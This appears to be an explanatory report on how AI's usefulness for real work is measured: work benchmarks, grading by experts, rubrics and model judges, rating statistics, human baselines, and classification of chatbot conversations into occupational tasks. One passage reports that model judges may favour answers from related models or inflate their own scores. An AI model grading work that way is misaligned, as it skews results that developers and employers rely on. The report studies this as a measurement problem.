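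Those same features make freelance projects unlike much of employees' work, which has to fit in with the rest of the company. Brand and Burnham consider the tidy packages in the Remote Labor Index fairly realistic for freelancers, who work with less context, but even freelancers talk to their clients. The agents had instructions not to ask questions. The freelancers who supplied the briefs had already finished the work, so they knew which details mattered and could include them. Noticing that something is missing and asking for it is a separate ability, which Scale Labs tests with another benchmark, HiL-Bench. The best model scores about 80% on it, and GPT-6 Astra scores 65%.

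Real projects are also hard for outsiders to inspect. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their 240 projects private, partly to protect personal information and partly so that developers can't train on them. As a result, other researchers can't check whether those briefs are fair or the verdicts sound. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page labels the benchmark "Not enough info" but doesn't explain the label.

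A test like Epoch's covers the narrowest range of work. We can learn almost nothing about nursing or accountancy from eleven tasks at one research group, and another research group might judge the same chart by different standards. Epoch can still act on the results, as it did when it handed part of its chart-making to AI, because the tasks come from its own work and it set the standards.

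## Grading work that has no single right answer

A chart or memo has no answer key, so a work benchmark's score depends on who judges the deliverable and how. Experts can compare two deliverables without knowing who made them, or a grader can check one against a rubric. An AI model can also do either job, and is then called a model judge.

### One reconciliation, graded three ways

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of month-end bookkeeping at invented companies. One is a small law firm that sometimes pays costs for its clients. The firm should record any cost a client is due to repay as an asset, not an expense. The task is to check the firm's list of these advances against its accounts and report anything recorded incorrectly. The main error is $23,500 in fees for contract lawyers, which the firm recorded as an expense.

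Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 found that the two balances matched at zero. It pointed out a $2,950 labelling mistake and concluded that the accounts needed no correction. It had found the lawyers' bills but hadn't opened the document that allowed the firm to recover the fees.

In a blind comparison like GDPval's, an accountant would see this answer next to a professional's. The professional's answer would mention the $23,500, which would prompt the accountant to check. The model would then almost certainly lose and get the same score as if it had submitted a blank page.

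The rubric for this task has 24 equally weighted criteria. One requires the answer to identify the lawyers' fees as a problem, and another requires it to give their total as $23,500. Muse Spark met 11 of the 24, or 46%, although it missed the error the task was built around. Some criteria are much easier to meet. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* shows that an answer earns a point just for reporting the zero balance in the accounts.

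APEX-Accounting uses a model judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to apply the rubric. The judge receives the request, one criterion and the final answer, and decides whether the answer meets the criterion. It doesn't receive the firm's files, so it can't catch a mistake that the rubric's writers didn't anticipate. DAYJOB's judge has more evidence, since it can open the delivered files and recalculate their figures.

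### How often graders agree

Patwardhan and colleagues scored each GDPval verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the professional's and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two verdicts H₁ and H₂ is

1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Two experts agreed 71% of the time on average, and an automated grader agreed with an expert 66% of the time. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement, so the grader was 16 points above chance, only about three-quarters of the experts' 21 points.

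To see what 71% implies for a single verdict, suppose that there are no ties, that every comparison has a correct verdict, and that each expert independently finds it with probability p. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.71

This gives a p of about 0.82, so a single expert's verdict would be wrong nearly one time in five, and the majority verdict of three experts about one time in twelve.

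Errors like these also pull win rates towards 50%. A model that should win 90% of its comparisons would win only about 76% of single verdicts. Collecting more verdicts would make the 76% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 90%, unless the researchers took a majority vote on each deliverable.

Some disagreement between graders reflects different preferences rather than error, since one client may want a short memo and another a thorough one. Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's, so it may well be lower than 71% for current models.

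Graders agree more when they apply a rubric. Pairs of accounting experts gave the same verdict on 92.8% of criteria, and DeepSeek V4 Flash matched the majority of three experts on 97.1%. A criterion such as whether an answer contains the figure $23,500 leaves little room for opinion. The rubric's writers have already made the difficult judgement about what to include.

Even an accurate judge can distort results when an answer must meet every criterion to pass. The judge marked as met 97.4% of the criteria that experts considered met, and the average task has 13.7 criteria. If its mistakes were independent, a perfect answer would pass only about 70% of the time (0.974^13.7). The true figure is probably higher, since mistakes tend to cluster on ambiguous criteria.

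Model judges can also grade the same work inconsistently. In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) had their judge grade the same 40 submissions repeatedly, and six received both a pass and a fail.

### What sways a grader

Appearance strongly affects blind comparisons. GPT-5 lost to professionals on GDPval mainly because of formatting errors. Penalizing such errors isn't necessarily bias, since a client would also object to a broken slide. Graders are biased when polish distracts them from a wrong answer. This may have happened when graders found BCG consultants' AI-assisted recommendations more persuasive even when the recommendations were wrong. Brand and Burnham say it is unclear what GDPval does to make experts judge work as paying customers would rather than by superficial features.

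A recognisable style can undermine blinding by revealing which model did the work. OpenAI's deliverables contained em dashes, and Claude's were often written in the first person. Patwardhan and colleagues left these signs in because removing them would have changed the work. Nobody knows whether graders who noticed them became harsher or more generous.

Longer answers can score higher under a rubric because each extra statement might meet another criterion. Mercor's judge penalises answers that hedge across several possibilities. In DAYJOB, 16% of the healthcare criteria and 8% of the finance criteria describe things a deliverable must not do. Neither approach accounts for the reader's time. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) found that AI agents doing audit work explained at length how they had reached an answer but were less clear about what the evidence showed. That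 makes the work slower to review, even if it meets every criterion.

Model judges may favour related models. GDPval's automated grader, which is based on GPT-5, agreed less with experts when it graded OpenAI's stronger models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with other evidence that models prefer their own answers. On DAYJOB, Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge and Claude Opus 5.5 came first, but its 13-point lead in healthcare is probably too large for such a bias to explain. On ShellBench, the judge was GPT-6.1 Sol, and two of the top three models were OpenAI's. Only 1.1 points separated those three, so a slight bias could have changed their order.

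Benchek and colleagues chose a judge model that was not among those being compared, then tested it for self-preference by having it grade its own attempts at the tasks. It gave itself 37.1%, far below the leading model's score. This is weak evidence that the judge was fair, because no expert graded the same attempts. An expert might have given them 30%, which would mean the judge had inflated its own score.

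Comparing the judge with experts is more informative. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the judge counted about 5% more criteria as met than the experts did, which would add roughly 2.5 points to the model's score of 51.5%. For Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it counted slightly fewer than the experts did. The sample was only 40 attempts per model, but the results suggest that a judge can favour a model from another company.

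### Ratings without an absolute standard

Comparing every new model with professionals is expensive, so some leaderboards compare models only with each other. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* turns blind comparisons of models' deliverables into Elo ratings. If two models have ratings R_A and R_B, the expected chance that A wins is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A rating lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64%, and a lead of 200 means 76%. These win rates depend only on the difference between ratings, so adding 500 points to every rating would change nothing. The scale therefore needs one fixed point, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. A model rated 1800 should beat it in 76% of comparisons, but a client might find both models' work excellent or reject both.

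Including professionals' work in the comparisons would help. Brand and Burnham note that the first version of Artificial Analysis's test left it out and so couldn't give a win-or-tie rate against people. The second version used professional work to anchor the scale, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. A model's lead over that anchor implies a win rate against professionals, but that rate is based on the test's own grading, not the verdicts of GDPval's experts.

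Elo ratings can also depend on technical settings. In the traditional method, the winner of each comparison gains K × (1 − P) points, where K is a number the organiser chooses and P is the winner's predicted chance of winning. When two equally rated models meet, the winner gains 16 points if K is 32 but only 8 if K is 16. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that Elo rankings varied greatly with such settings. The Bradley–Terry method avoids the problem by finding the set of ratings that best fits all the comparisons at once.

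### Sampling error

Even perfect graders would leave some uncertainty, because a benchmark contains only a sample of possible tasks. The standard error of a success rate p on n tasks is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a rate of 50% on GDPval's 220 public tasks, the standard error is 3.4 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 43% to 57%. If all 1,980 verdicts on a model were independent, the standard error would be 1.1 points, but verdicts on the same task tend to be similar, so the actual standard error is between 1.1 and 3.4 points. Regrading the same tasks reduces noise from graders but doesn't show how the model would do on other tasks.

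Comparisons between models can be more precise than this suggests. All the models do the same tasks, so researchers can compare them task by task, which removes much of the effect of differences in task difficulty. Benchek and colleagues told the models apart in 34 of 36 pairs using only 160 tasks.

Rare successes are much harder to compare. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 2.6% of accounting tasks on all eight attempts, the highest rate, compared with 1.9% for Claude Fable 5, a difference of about one task.

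### Partial credit, full passes and repeated success

The same results can produce very different scores, depending on the scoring method. Averaging the share of criteria met gives partial credit. A full pass requires meeting every criterion in a single attempt, and a stricter measure counts only tasks that the model passes on every attempt.

| Benchmark and model | Partial credit | Full pass, one attempt | Full pass, every attempt |
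|---|---|---|---|
| FinancialAuditBench, Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.8% | 69.2% | 44.4% (eight attempts) |
| APEX-Accounting, Claude Fable 5 | 56.4% | 9.5% | 1.9% (eight attempts) |
| ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra | not reported | 62.5% | 48.8% (three attempts) |

Partial credit is useful for comparing models on hard tasks. Kern, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the AI Productivity Index for Accounting*, report that at least one model earned some credit on over 95% of tasks, but on 58% of tasks, no model earned a full pass. Partial credit is a poor guide to whether work is usable. The best models Epoch tested met 65% of criteria without producing one acceptable deliverable.

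Opus 5.5 failed some audit tasks much more often than others. If it had the same 69.2% chance of passing every task, it would pass all eight attempts on only about 5% of them (0.692⁸). It actually did so on 20 of 45 tasks (44.4%). An auditor who found out which tasks it tends to fail could rely on it much more for the rest.

The audit rubrics check about ten items in each document, much as a senior auditor samples a junior's work. Huang and colleagues warn that a document may pass every check and still contain errors elsewhere.

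Requiring a full pass can also be too strict. One ShellBench task is to choose a restaurant that everyone in a group can reach, afford and eat at, and to name the files that established the budget and timing. Of 531 attempts, 522 chose the right restaurant, but only 152 passed. Another 331 failed only because they didn't name the required files, so they scored the same as an attempt that recommended a closed restaurant. Most people would have been happy with the recommendation. Giving important criteria more weight would help here and in the law firm's case, though someone would have to decide which ones are important.

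### Twelve accountants

A score of 56% means little unless we know how people would do. Barton (2026) reports in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* that Mercor hired 12 licensed accountants, averaging about five and a half years' experience, to do simplified versions of APEX-Accounting tasks. In four month-end scenarios, they searched a company's files for the right numbers, did the calculations and delivered a table. They scored about 37% on average. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and took under ten minutes each time, while most of the accountants' attempts took between half an hour and three hours.

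Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helped the accountants, but the models' perfect scores left no room for improvement. Eighteen months earlier, the best models had scored below the accountants' average.

The gap is far too large to be due to chance, even with only 12 people. It shows that the model was better at finding and combining details in an unfamiliar set of files, and that a low score on a difficult rubric doesn't mean people would do better.

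The result doesn't show that the model is better at an accountant's job. The participants had no colleagues to ask and no knowledge of the company from earlier months. They may also have checked their work less carefully than someone responsible for real accounts would. Mercor originally designed the tasks to make models fail, and overlooking one number could lose most of the points. The task writers expected a junior accountant to score 30% and a mid-level one 55%.

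Other experts did far better on the original benchmark. As a quality check, Benchek and colleagues gave 20 of its tasks to experts who hadn't seen them. The experts' answers differed from the reference answers on only 3 of 276 criteria. The tasks weren't the same as those in Mercor's study, and these experts may have had more experience or time, but the contrast with 37% shows how much a human baseline can vary.

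*MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of building financial spreadsheets, leaves out a human baseline because people's pass rate would depend on their experience, how long they had and whether anyone reviewed their work. That is a good reason to test people under several conditions rather than leave them out.

### The same model in different scaffolds

ShellBench tested 12 models in five scaffolds, which it calls "harnesses", with three levels of reasoning effort. Its 100 tasks are everyday requests to a personal assistant, not paid work, but running the same models in several scaffolds makes it possible to separate the model's effect from the scaffold's.

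On average, the choice of scaffold hardly mattered. The five scaffolds' average pass rates ranged from 42.9% to 45.2%, while the models' ranged from 18.8% to 62.5%. Differences between models accounted for 95.7% of the variation in scores, and differences between scaffolds for 0.4%. The models' share is so high partly because the test included some very weak models. Among the top five models, it was 65.6%, and the scaffolds' share was 16.5%.

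Individual models could gain or lose a lot:

| Pass rate | Pi | Hermes | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% | 64.7% | 55.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.0% | 65.3% | 63.0% |
| Muse Wonder Full | 56.0% | 44.6% | 38.1% |

A buyer who saw only the results from Pi would choose Astra over Fable, but one who saw only the results from Claude Code would choose Fable. Some of these differences come from habits that matter only under a particular rubric. In eight of nine attempts at the restaurant task in the Codex scaffold, GPT-6.1 Sol failed solely because it didn't name its sources. In OpenClaw, that happened in one of nine attempts.

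Spending limits can affect scores even more. With a budget of $1 per accounting task, Claude Fable 5 scored 11.8% and Muse Spark 1.1 scored 47.2%. With $50, Fable rose to 55.2% and overtook Muse Spark, which gained only 4.7 points. Because Fable's prices were higher, $1 bought it very little working time, and it scored zero on 39% of tasks.

Models don't always score higher when they can process more text or use more reasoning effort. Three models did slightly better on APEX-Accounting with a limit on how much text they could process than without one, perhaps because the limit led them to settle on an answer. On ShellBench, increasing the reasoning effort from lowest to highest raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's pass rate by 19.1 points but lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's by 4.1. An employer who runs a model with a different scaffold, text limit or effort setting from the benchmark's may therefore get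 quite different results.

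## How conversations become a record of tasks

Usage data starts with a conversation, and someone has to decide afterwards what task it belonged to, whereas a work benchmark starts with a written task. AI companies have too many conversations for people to read, and users often mention private matters in them. The companies therefore have AI models read a sample and pass on only summaries and totals.

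### One conversation in Clio

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that Anthropic built to turn conversations into a record of tasks. In an invented example, Dana, who owns a small physiotherapy clinic in Ohio, asks Claude to write a polite reminder to Mr Reyes, a patient who owes the clinic $400. She then asks for a firmer draft. Next she asks for a spreadsheet formula that adds up unpaid invoices by month. The formula produces an error, so she pastes the error message into the chat and gets a corrected version. Finally, she asks what late fee clinics usually charge.

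Clio would handle this conversation in five steps:

1. A model answers set questions about the conversation, such as what the user wants. Its instructions tell it to omit private details, so the answer might be "write a reminder about an overdue medical bill", with no mention of Dana, Mr Reyes or Ohio. An ordinary program collects simple facts, such as the number of messages.
2. Software converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the summaries into a chosen number of clusters. It assigns each summary to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats. Dana's summary would probably join other requests for payment reminders.
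3. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few user accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of attacks on the system, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of too few.
4. A model reads a sample of the summaries in each remaining cluster and writes a title and description, again without private details.
5. Another model grades each description for privacy, from 1 if it could identify a person to 5 if it is entirely general. Clio removes the clusters that fail.

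Clio also sorts the clusters into broader categories, so analysts can start with a few dozen categories and work down to thousands of narrower ones. The broadest categories can be too vague to be useful. In a test on public chats, "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields" included both a question about how to reduce the load on a graphics chip and a request for examples of things that are "epistemologically real but not metaphysically real".

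Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations costs $49, so a company can repeat the process every few months. Repeating GDPval that often would be hard because it takes 2,000 hours of expert grading per model.

But Clio leaves out some of Dana's work at the first step if the summary mentions the letter and not the spreadsheet. When people checked 100 randomly chosen conversations, they judged 93% of the summaries accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations on several topics left out some requests. The third step drops tasks that only a handful of people bring to Claude, so this unusual work never appears in the results.

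### Matching conversations to O*NET

Researchers can't compare Clio's clusters directly with employment statistics, because the clusters don't correspond to occupations. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports that began in 2025, solves this by matching conversations to O*NET tasks. For the first report, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) used a million conversations from Claude's free and Pro plans. They first used a model to keep only the conversations that "possibly" involved an occupational task.

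O*NET has too many tasks for the model to read at once, so the researchers arranged them in a tree with 12 broad groups, 474 narrower ones and 19,530 individual tasks. The model picks one of the 12 groups, then one of about 40 narrower groups within it, then one of about 40 tasks within that. It might assign Dana's conversation to notifying customers of overdue accounts, a bill collector's task. If several occupations share a task, the researchers split its conversations equally among them.

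Computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 37.2% of the conversations in the first report, followed by arts, design, entertainment, sports and media at 10.3%. Handa and colleagues also found that AI was used for at least a quarter of tasks in about 36% of occupations, and for at least three quarters in about 4%.

These last figures depend on a low threshold. A task counted as using AI if it had at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts, in a sample of up to a million conversations. When people checked 150 of the model's task assignments, 86% were acceptable. If the other 14% reflects the error rate across the whole sample, up to 140,000 conversations were assigned to the wrong task, an average of about seven for every task in O*NET. Errors aren't spread evenly, so some tasks may have reached 15 conversations through mistakes alone.

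About 57% of occupations used AI for at least 10% of their tasks. Handa and colleagues compared this with the *GPTs are GPTs* forecast of 80% of workers. The first figure is a share of occupations and the second is a share of workers, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much of AI's potential remains unused.

The Index assigns each task to the occupation whose workers normally do it, but the user may have a different job or none. For example, someone planning their own meals counts towards dietitians. Even after the screening step, 23% of the conversations weren't for work. The method also ignores difficulty, so a request for a basic omelette recipe can count as a cook's task.

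### Automation and augmentation

The Index also records how people work with Claude. Automation means that the user delegates the task, and augmentation means that the user collaborates on it. A model assigns each conversation one of five patterns:

| Pattern | Group | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Automation | Asking Claude to format a document |
| Feedback loop | Automation | Pasting in error messages until the code works |
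| Task iteration | Augmentation | Asking for a draft, then for changes |
| Learning | Augmentation | Asking how neural networks work |
| Validation | Augmentation | Asking Claude to check a finished database query |

Dana's work on the letter is task iteration, her work on the formula is a feedback loop, and her question about late fees is learning. The model has to assign one pattern to the whole conversation, which could therefore count as either automation or augmentation.

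In December 2024, augmentation accounted for 57% of conversations and automation for 43%. Automation then briefly overtook augmentation. Anthropic reports that in November 2025 augmentation rose 5 points to 52% and automation fell 4 points to 45%. The trade news site PPC Land reports the latest figure, 53% augmentation in February 2026.

Shifts of this size are hard to interpret. Anthropic connected the November change partly with new product features, such as file creation, so people's attitude to delegation may not have changed. The labels are also imperfect. When Handa and colleagues checked 150 conversations, people agreed with the model's choice of pattern 90.7% of the time. If every error had labeled automation as augmentation, the true share of augmentation in the first report could have been as low as 48%. In practice many errors would cancel out, and confusing learning with validation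 wouldn't affect the split.

Companies can connect their own software to Claude through an API, an interface that lets programs send requests without a chat window. In its September 2025 report, Anthropic classified 77% of this business use as automation, compared with about 50% of use on the Claude.ai website.

Part of this difference arises because the classifier has only the conversation to work from. Suppose a firm's program sends Claude one invoice at a time and asks for the total. Nobody replies in the conversation, so it looks like complete delegation, even if an accountant checks every total afterwards. The 77% figure is also out of date, as PPC Land reports that automation in API traffic had fallen sharply by February 2026. It attributes the fall to a change in how workflows were classified, so the fall is poor evidence that businesses have become less willing to delegate.

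The two categories are also a poor guide to AI's effect on jobs. If a shop owner spends an hour improving an advertisement with Claude, the conversation counts as augmentation, even though the owner might otherwise have hired a copywriter. A conversation in which an employee delegates a dull task counts as automation, but the employee may spend the time saved on better work.

### The June 2026 report

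Each of the earlier reports used a seven-day sample, but for the June 2026 report Anthropic sampled conversations continuously and could follow usage hour by hour. Personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Recipe requests were 2.3 times as common at 6 p.m. as on average. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, conversations about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May.

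These rhythms make the older figures less reliable. The task shares in the first report are based on data from 16 to 23 December 2024, when many offices were winding down for Christmas. A sample from mid-April would have overstated the demand for tax advice.

Anthropic also began to label what each conversation produced, using more than 30 categories. The most common outputs were explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Anthropic counted 93% of conversations as producing an output, but the share is that high only because an explanation in the chat counts as one. About a third of conversations produced written deliverables, such as documents and presentations, and about a sixth produced code and technical work. These two groups, about half of all conversations, most resemble the tasks in GDPval.

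The type of output often doesn't reveal its purpose. Among conversations that produced plans or strategies, 44% were for work and 49% were personal, since the category includes both business plans and travel itineraries.

The third addition was a survey. Anthropic linked the answers of about 9,700 users to samples of their sessions to compare their stated occupations with the tasks they brought to Claude. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. Anthropic suggests that managers use Claude for tasks other than management. Dana, for example, runs a clinic, but her conversation counts as a bill collector's work. Some of the gap could also come from managers being more willing to answer surveys.

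People who delegated more were also more optimistic about AI's effect on their pay and job prospects. Enthusiasm for AI might explain both, though the relationship remained when Anthropic controlled for how long people had used Claude.

The report gives no new overall split between automation and augmentation. Its example of a feedback loop is a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. In the first report, such a request would have counted as task iteration. If the classifier now follows the newer example, Dana's letter would move from augmentation to automation, even though she did nothing differently.

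In mid-November 2026, the web page for Anthropic's Index still listed its last update as 26 June. The newer studies focus on scientists. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyses 207,000 research sessions. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) study over half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 scientists. All of these users had enrolled in a plan for academic researchers, so Liao and colleagues didn't have to guess their profession from their messages. Scientists asked for clarification, checks or revisions after about a third of their requests.

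### OpenAI's study of ChatGPT

OpenAI's closest equivalent to the Index is *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025). The sample was about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, according to Harvard's HBS AI Institute, and software removed personal details before models classified the messages. United Nations University points out that the study covers only consumer accounts, so it leaves out business and education customers. It also excludes users under 18 and people who weren't logged in.

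Chatterji and colleagues classified individual messages rather than whole conversations, because some people keep one long conversation that jumps between topics, and a single label would describe it badly. A message such as "make it firmer" means little by itself, so they also gave the classifying model up to ten earlier messages. The model labeled each message as work or non-work without any information about the user's job.

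Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% of the ChatGPT messages in the sample in mid-2024 to 73% a year later. Work messages also increased, to 3.4 times their earlier number, but other messages increased to 8 times theirs. Work use may have grown even faster, because the sample excludes business accounts, and anyone whose employer bought one would have moved their work messages there.

Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together made up nearly 80% of use. The researchers also sorted messages by intent. "Asking" seeks information or advice, "Doing" requests a product such as text or code, and "Expressing" does neither. Asking accounted for 49% of all messages, Doing for 40% and Expressing for 11%, but Doing made up 56% of work messages, according to United Nations University.

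### Conversations, messages and people

The studies count different things:

| | Economic Index | ChatGPT study | *Science at the Frontier* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Conversation | Message | Message, averaged over scientists |
| Work categories | About 19,500 O*NET tasks | 332 O*NET work activities | Scientific activities |
| Type of use | Automation or augmentation | Asking, Doing or Expressing | Whether the scientist follows up |
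| User's occupation | Inferred from the task, except in the survey | Not given to the classifier | Known from the plan |

The ChatGPT study took its approach to work activities from an earlier study of Microsoft's Copilot. Because these activities aren't tied to single occupations, the classifier doesn't have to assign a letter about an unpaid bill to either a bill collector or a clinic manager. However, the results provide less information about any particular job.

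Results can vary greatly depending on whether a study counts conversations, messages or users. Suppose 90 people each send a chatbot one question unrelated to coding, and one programmer has 10 coding conversations of 30 messages each. Coding then makes up 10% of conversations, 77% of messages and 1% of users. All three figures are correct, but the share of users shows how widely people have adopted AI for coding, while the share of messages is closer to how much work they do with it.

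Real data is less extreme, at least for two of these units. Handa and colleagues found that occupations' shares hardly changed when they counted accounts instead of conversations. Messages are harder to compare, especially now that agents do longer tasks. Anthropic's June report found that the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 exchanges, while the median session that produced one in Claude Code, its coding agent, took one user request. Counting messages would give the chat about 13 times as much weight for the same kind of text.

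The two schemes also classify types of use differently. When Dana asks for a firmer letter, the message counts as Doing in OpenAI's scheme because she wants a piece of writing. In Anthropic's original scheme, it is a sign of augmentation because she is refining a draft. The 40% for Doing and the 45% for automation therefore measure different things.

The shares also depend on which conversations are counted. Programming made up 4.2% of ChatGPT messages, compared with 37.2% for computer and mathematical occupations on Claude. The ChatGPT figure includes messages unrelated to work, whereas the Index first removes conversations without an occupational task. Among ChatGPT's work messages, technical help, which is mostly programming, made up about 10%. Counting only work messages therefore closes just a small part of the gap, and most of the rest probably reflects differences between the two products'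 users.

### Checking the labels

The main way to test a classifier is to have people read some of the conversations and judge its labels. For Claude, these checks gave the following results:

| Label | Conversations checked | Judged correct or acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Clio's cluster | 5,904 | about 97% |
| Index: one of 12 broad groups | 150 | 95.3% |
| Index: one of 474 narrower groups | 150 | 91.3% |
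| Index: O*NET task | 150 | 86% |
| Index: collaboration pattern | 150 | 90.7% |

The model misplaces about 5% of the conversations at each level of the tree, so figures for job families are more reliable than figures for single tasks. The 86% figure comes from only 150 conversations, so it has a margin of error of about 6 points either way. Those conversations also came from users who had sent Anthropic feedback, so they may not be typical.

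Tamkin and colleagues also tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they already knew, and it put 94% in the correct category out of 20. This test is easier than real use because Claude wrote each conversation to fit a particular topic, whereas people like Dana move between several.

OpenAI's researchers couldn't read their users' messages, so they tested their classifiers on WildChat, a public collection of chats. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on the study, reports that the test used 149 conversations and that the human annotators often disagreed, in which case no classifier could match them all.

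Another drawback of WildChat is that a classifier that passes a test on it may do worse on the conversations it is meant for. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a trial in which three outside research groups tested their questions on WildChat before applying them to Claude conversations through Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. WildChat contains more casual and creative chats than Claude's traffic, and some questions that had worked well on it produced misleading categories on Claude conversations.

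Some O*NET tasks are worded so broadly that they can include conversations that belong under another task or under none. The most common tasks in the first Index involved modifying software to correct errors or improve its performance. Dana's broken formula could easily count as one of them, although fixing a spreadsheet isn't software development. In its January 2026 report, Anthropic found over 3,000 different tasks on Claude.ai, and the top ten accounted for 24% of conversations. Broad wording may explain some of that concentration.

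Conversations with several purposes are another source of error. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) estimates that roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations span multiple topics, but each goes into only one cluster. The effect on the Index seems modest, since Handa and colleagues got similar results when they allowed up to three tasks per conversation. But the omissions could matter a lot for rare tasks. If people mostly ask for spreadsheet formulas in the middle of other conversations, a record with one task per conversation will undercount those requests.

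Models will also give an answer when the conversation doesn't support one. In an example from the appendix, Claude is asked about every user's attitude to running, and might conclude that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes it because they seem to prefer sitting down. Anthropic advises researchers to include an option such as "not applicable". It also warns that two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so a small difference in size between clusters may mean nothing. The 3% error rate for clusters applies only to the topic of a conversation, because Tamkin and colleagues didn't test labels for users' emotions or Claude's behaviour.

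A reliable classifier still gives different results when the question changes. Stanford's SALT Lab, one of the groups in the trial, found that people set the direction while Claude assisted in nearly three-quarters of conversations. Under a different definition, 53% of conversations counted as augmentation in February 2026. The samples came from different months, but the definitions also matter because someone can set the direction and still delegate all the work.

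Researchers can check labels against records of what the software did, which don't depend on anyone's interpretation of a conversation. In a study of Claude Code, Anthropic compared its labels with automatic logs of whether each session had added or deleted code. The logs showed such changes in over 90% of the sessions that its classifier had labelled as creating or modifying code. This check wouldn't work for Dana's letter, because she would have sent it from her own email program.

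## Estimating success and time saved from conversations

Usage data shows what people try to do with AI, but seldom whether they succeed. Suppose Dana, the clinic owner in the earlier example, stops writing after Claude corrects her spreadsheet formula. The formula may have worked, or she may have given up and totaled the invoices by hand. The transcript looks the same either way. Researchers rely on users' ratings, or have a model judge whether the task succeeded and estimate how long it would have taken a person without AI.

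### Microsoft's Copilot study

*Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) analyzed two samples of about 100,000 US conversations each with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, from January to September 2024. One was a random sample of all conversations, and the other included only conversations in which the user had clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

The study matched each conversation to O*NET's 332 intermediate work activities, separately for the user's goal and for what the AI did. For example, when a user asks about a faulty computer, the user is resolving a computer problem and the AI is giving technical advice. In 40% of conversations, the two sets of activities did not overlap.

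The study has three measures of success for each activity:

- Positive feedback is the share of rated conversations that got a thumbs-up.
- The completion rate is the share of conversations in which a model, GPT-4o-mini, judged that the AI had completed the user's task. Partial completion doesn't count.
- Scope is how much of the whole activity the AI could handle with the ability it showed in the conversation. GPT-4o rated this on a six-point scale, and the scope share is the proportion of conversations rated "moderate" or higher.

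Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come directly from users, but the users who give them may not be typical, and people doing some kinds of task may be harder to please. The researchers therefore relied mainly on task completion. Activities with higher completion rates also tended to get more positive feedback (correlation above 0.75). Both measures were high for writing and low for visual design and data analysis.

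The completion labels are much less reliable for single conversations. In a later check on public chats, the classifier's agreement with human raters was 0.29 and 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The human raters' agreement with each other was 0.25, so the low scores are largely due to transcripts that are hard to judge. Random errors cancel out over thousands of conversations, but a shared error, such as a tendency to accept confident wrong answers, would not.

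Tomlinson and colleagues combined these measures into an AI applicability score for each occupation i:

aᵢ = Σⱼ 1[fⱼ ≥ 0.0005] · cⱼ · sⱼ · wᵢⱼ

Here fⱼ is activity j's share of all Copilot use, cⱼ its completion rate, sⱼ its scope share and wᵢⱼ its weight in occupation i, based on O*NET's ratings of importance and relevance. The term in square brackets equals 1 if the activity makes up at least 0.05% of use and 0 otherwise. The researchers calculate one score from users' goals and another from the AI's actions, then average the two.

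Suppose an occupation is 50% writing, 30% data analysis and 20% moving goods. Writing has a completion rate of 80% and a scope share of 60%, for data analysis the figures are 60% and 40%, and hardly anyone asks Copilot about moving goods. The score is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.31. If writing's share of usage fell just below the 0.05% threshold, the score would drop to 0.07, even if the AI were just as good at writing.

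Media and communication workers had one of the highest average scores, 0.38, and home health aides and nursing assistants had one of the lowest, 0.04. These scores are useful only for comparing occupations, because the results depend heavily on the threshold chosen. With a threshold of 1% of use, almost no workers would have half of their work represented in the data, and with 0.01% almost all would.

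Success also has less influence on the ranking than the formula suggests. A ranking based only on which activities pass the threshold has a rank correlation of 0.88 with the final one. Including completion and scope in the score does move some occupations a long way. Customer service representatives rise from 35th to 7th, and special effects artists fall from the top 3% to the middle. But for most occupations, the score mainly measures how much of the work resembles what people ask Copilot about. Tomlinson and colleagues reply that heavy use is itself a sign of success, since people tend to stop using a tool that doesn't work for them.

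The US Bureau of Labor Statistics now uses these scores in its AI exposure categories. The scores describe a chatbot from 2024, before agents were common, so they probably understate what current models can do, especially in visual design.

### Five measures that Claude assigns

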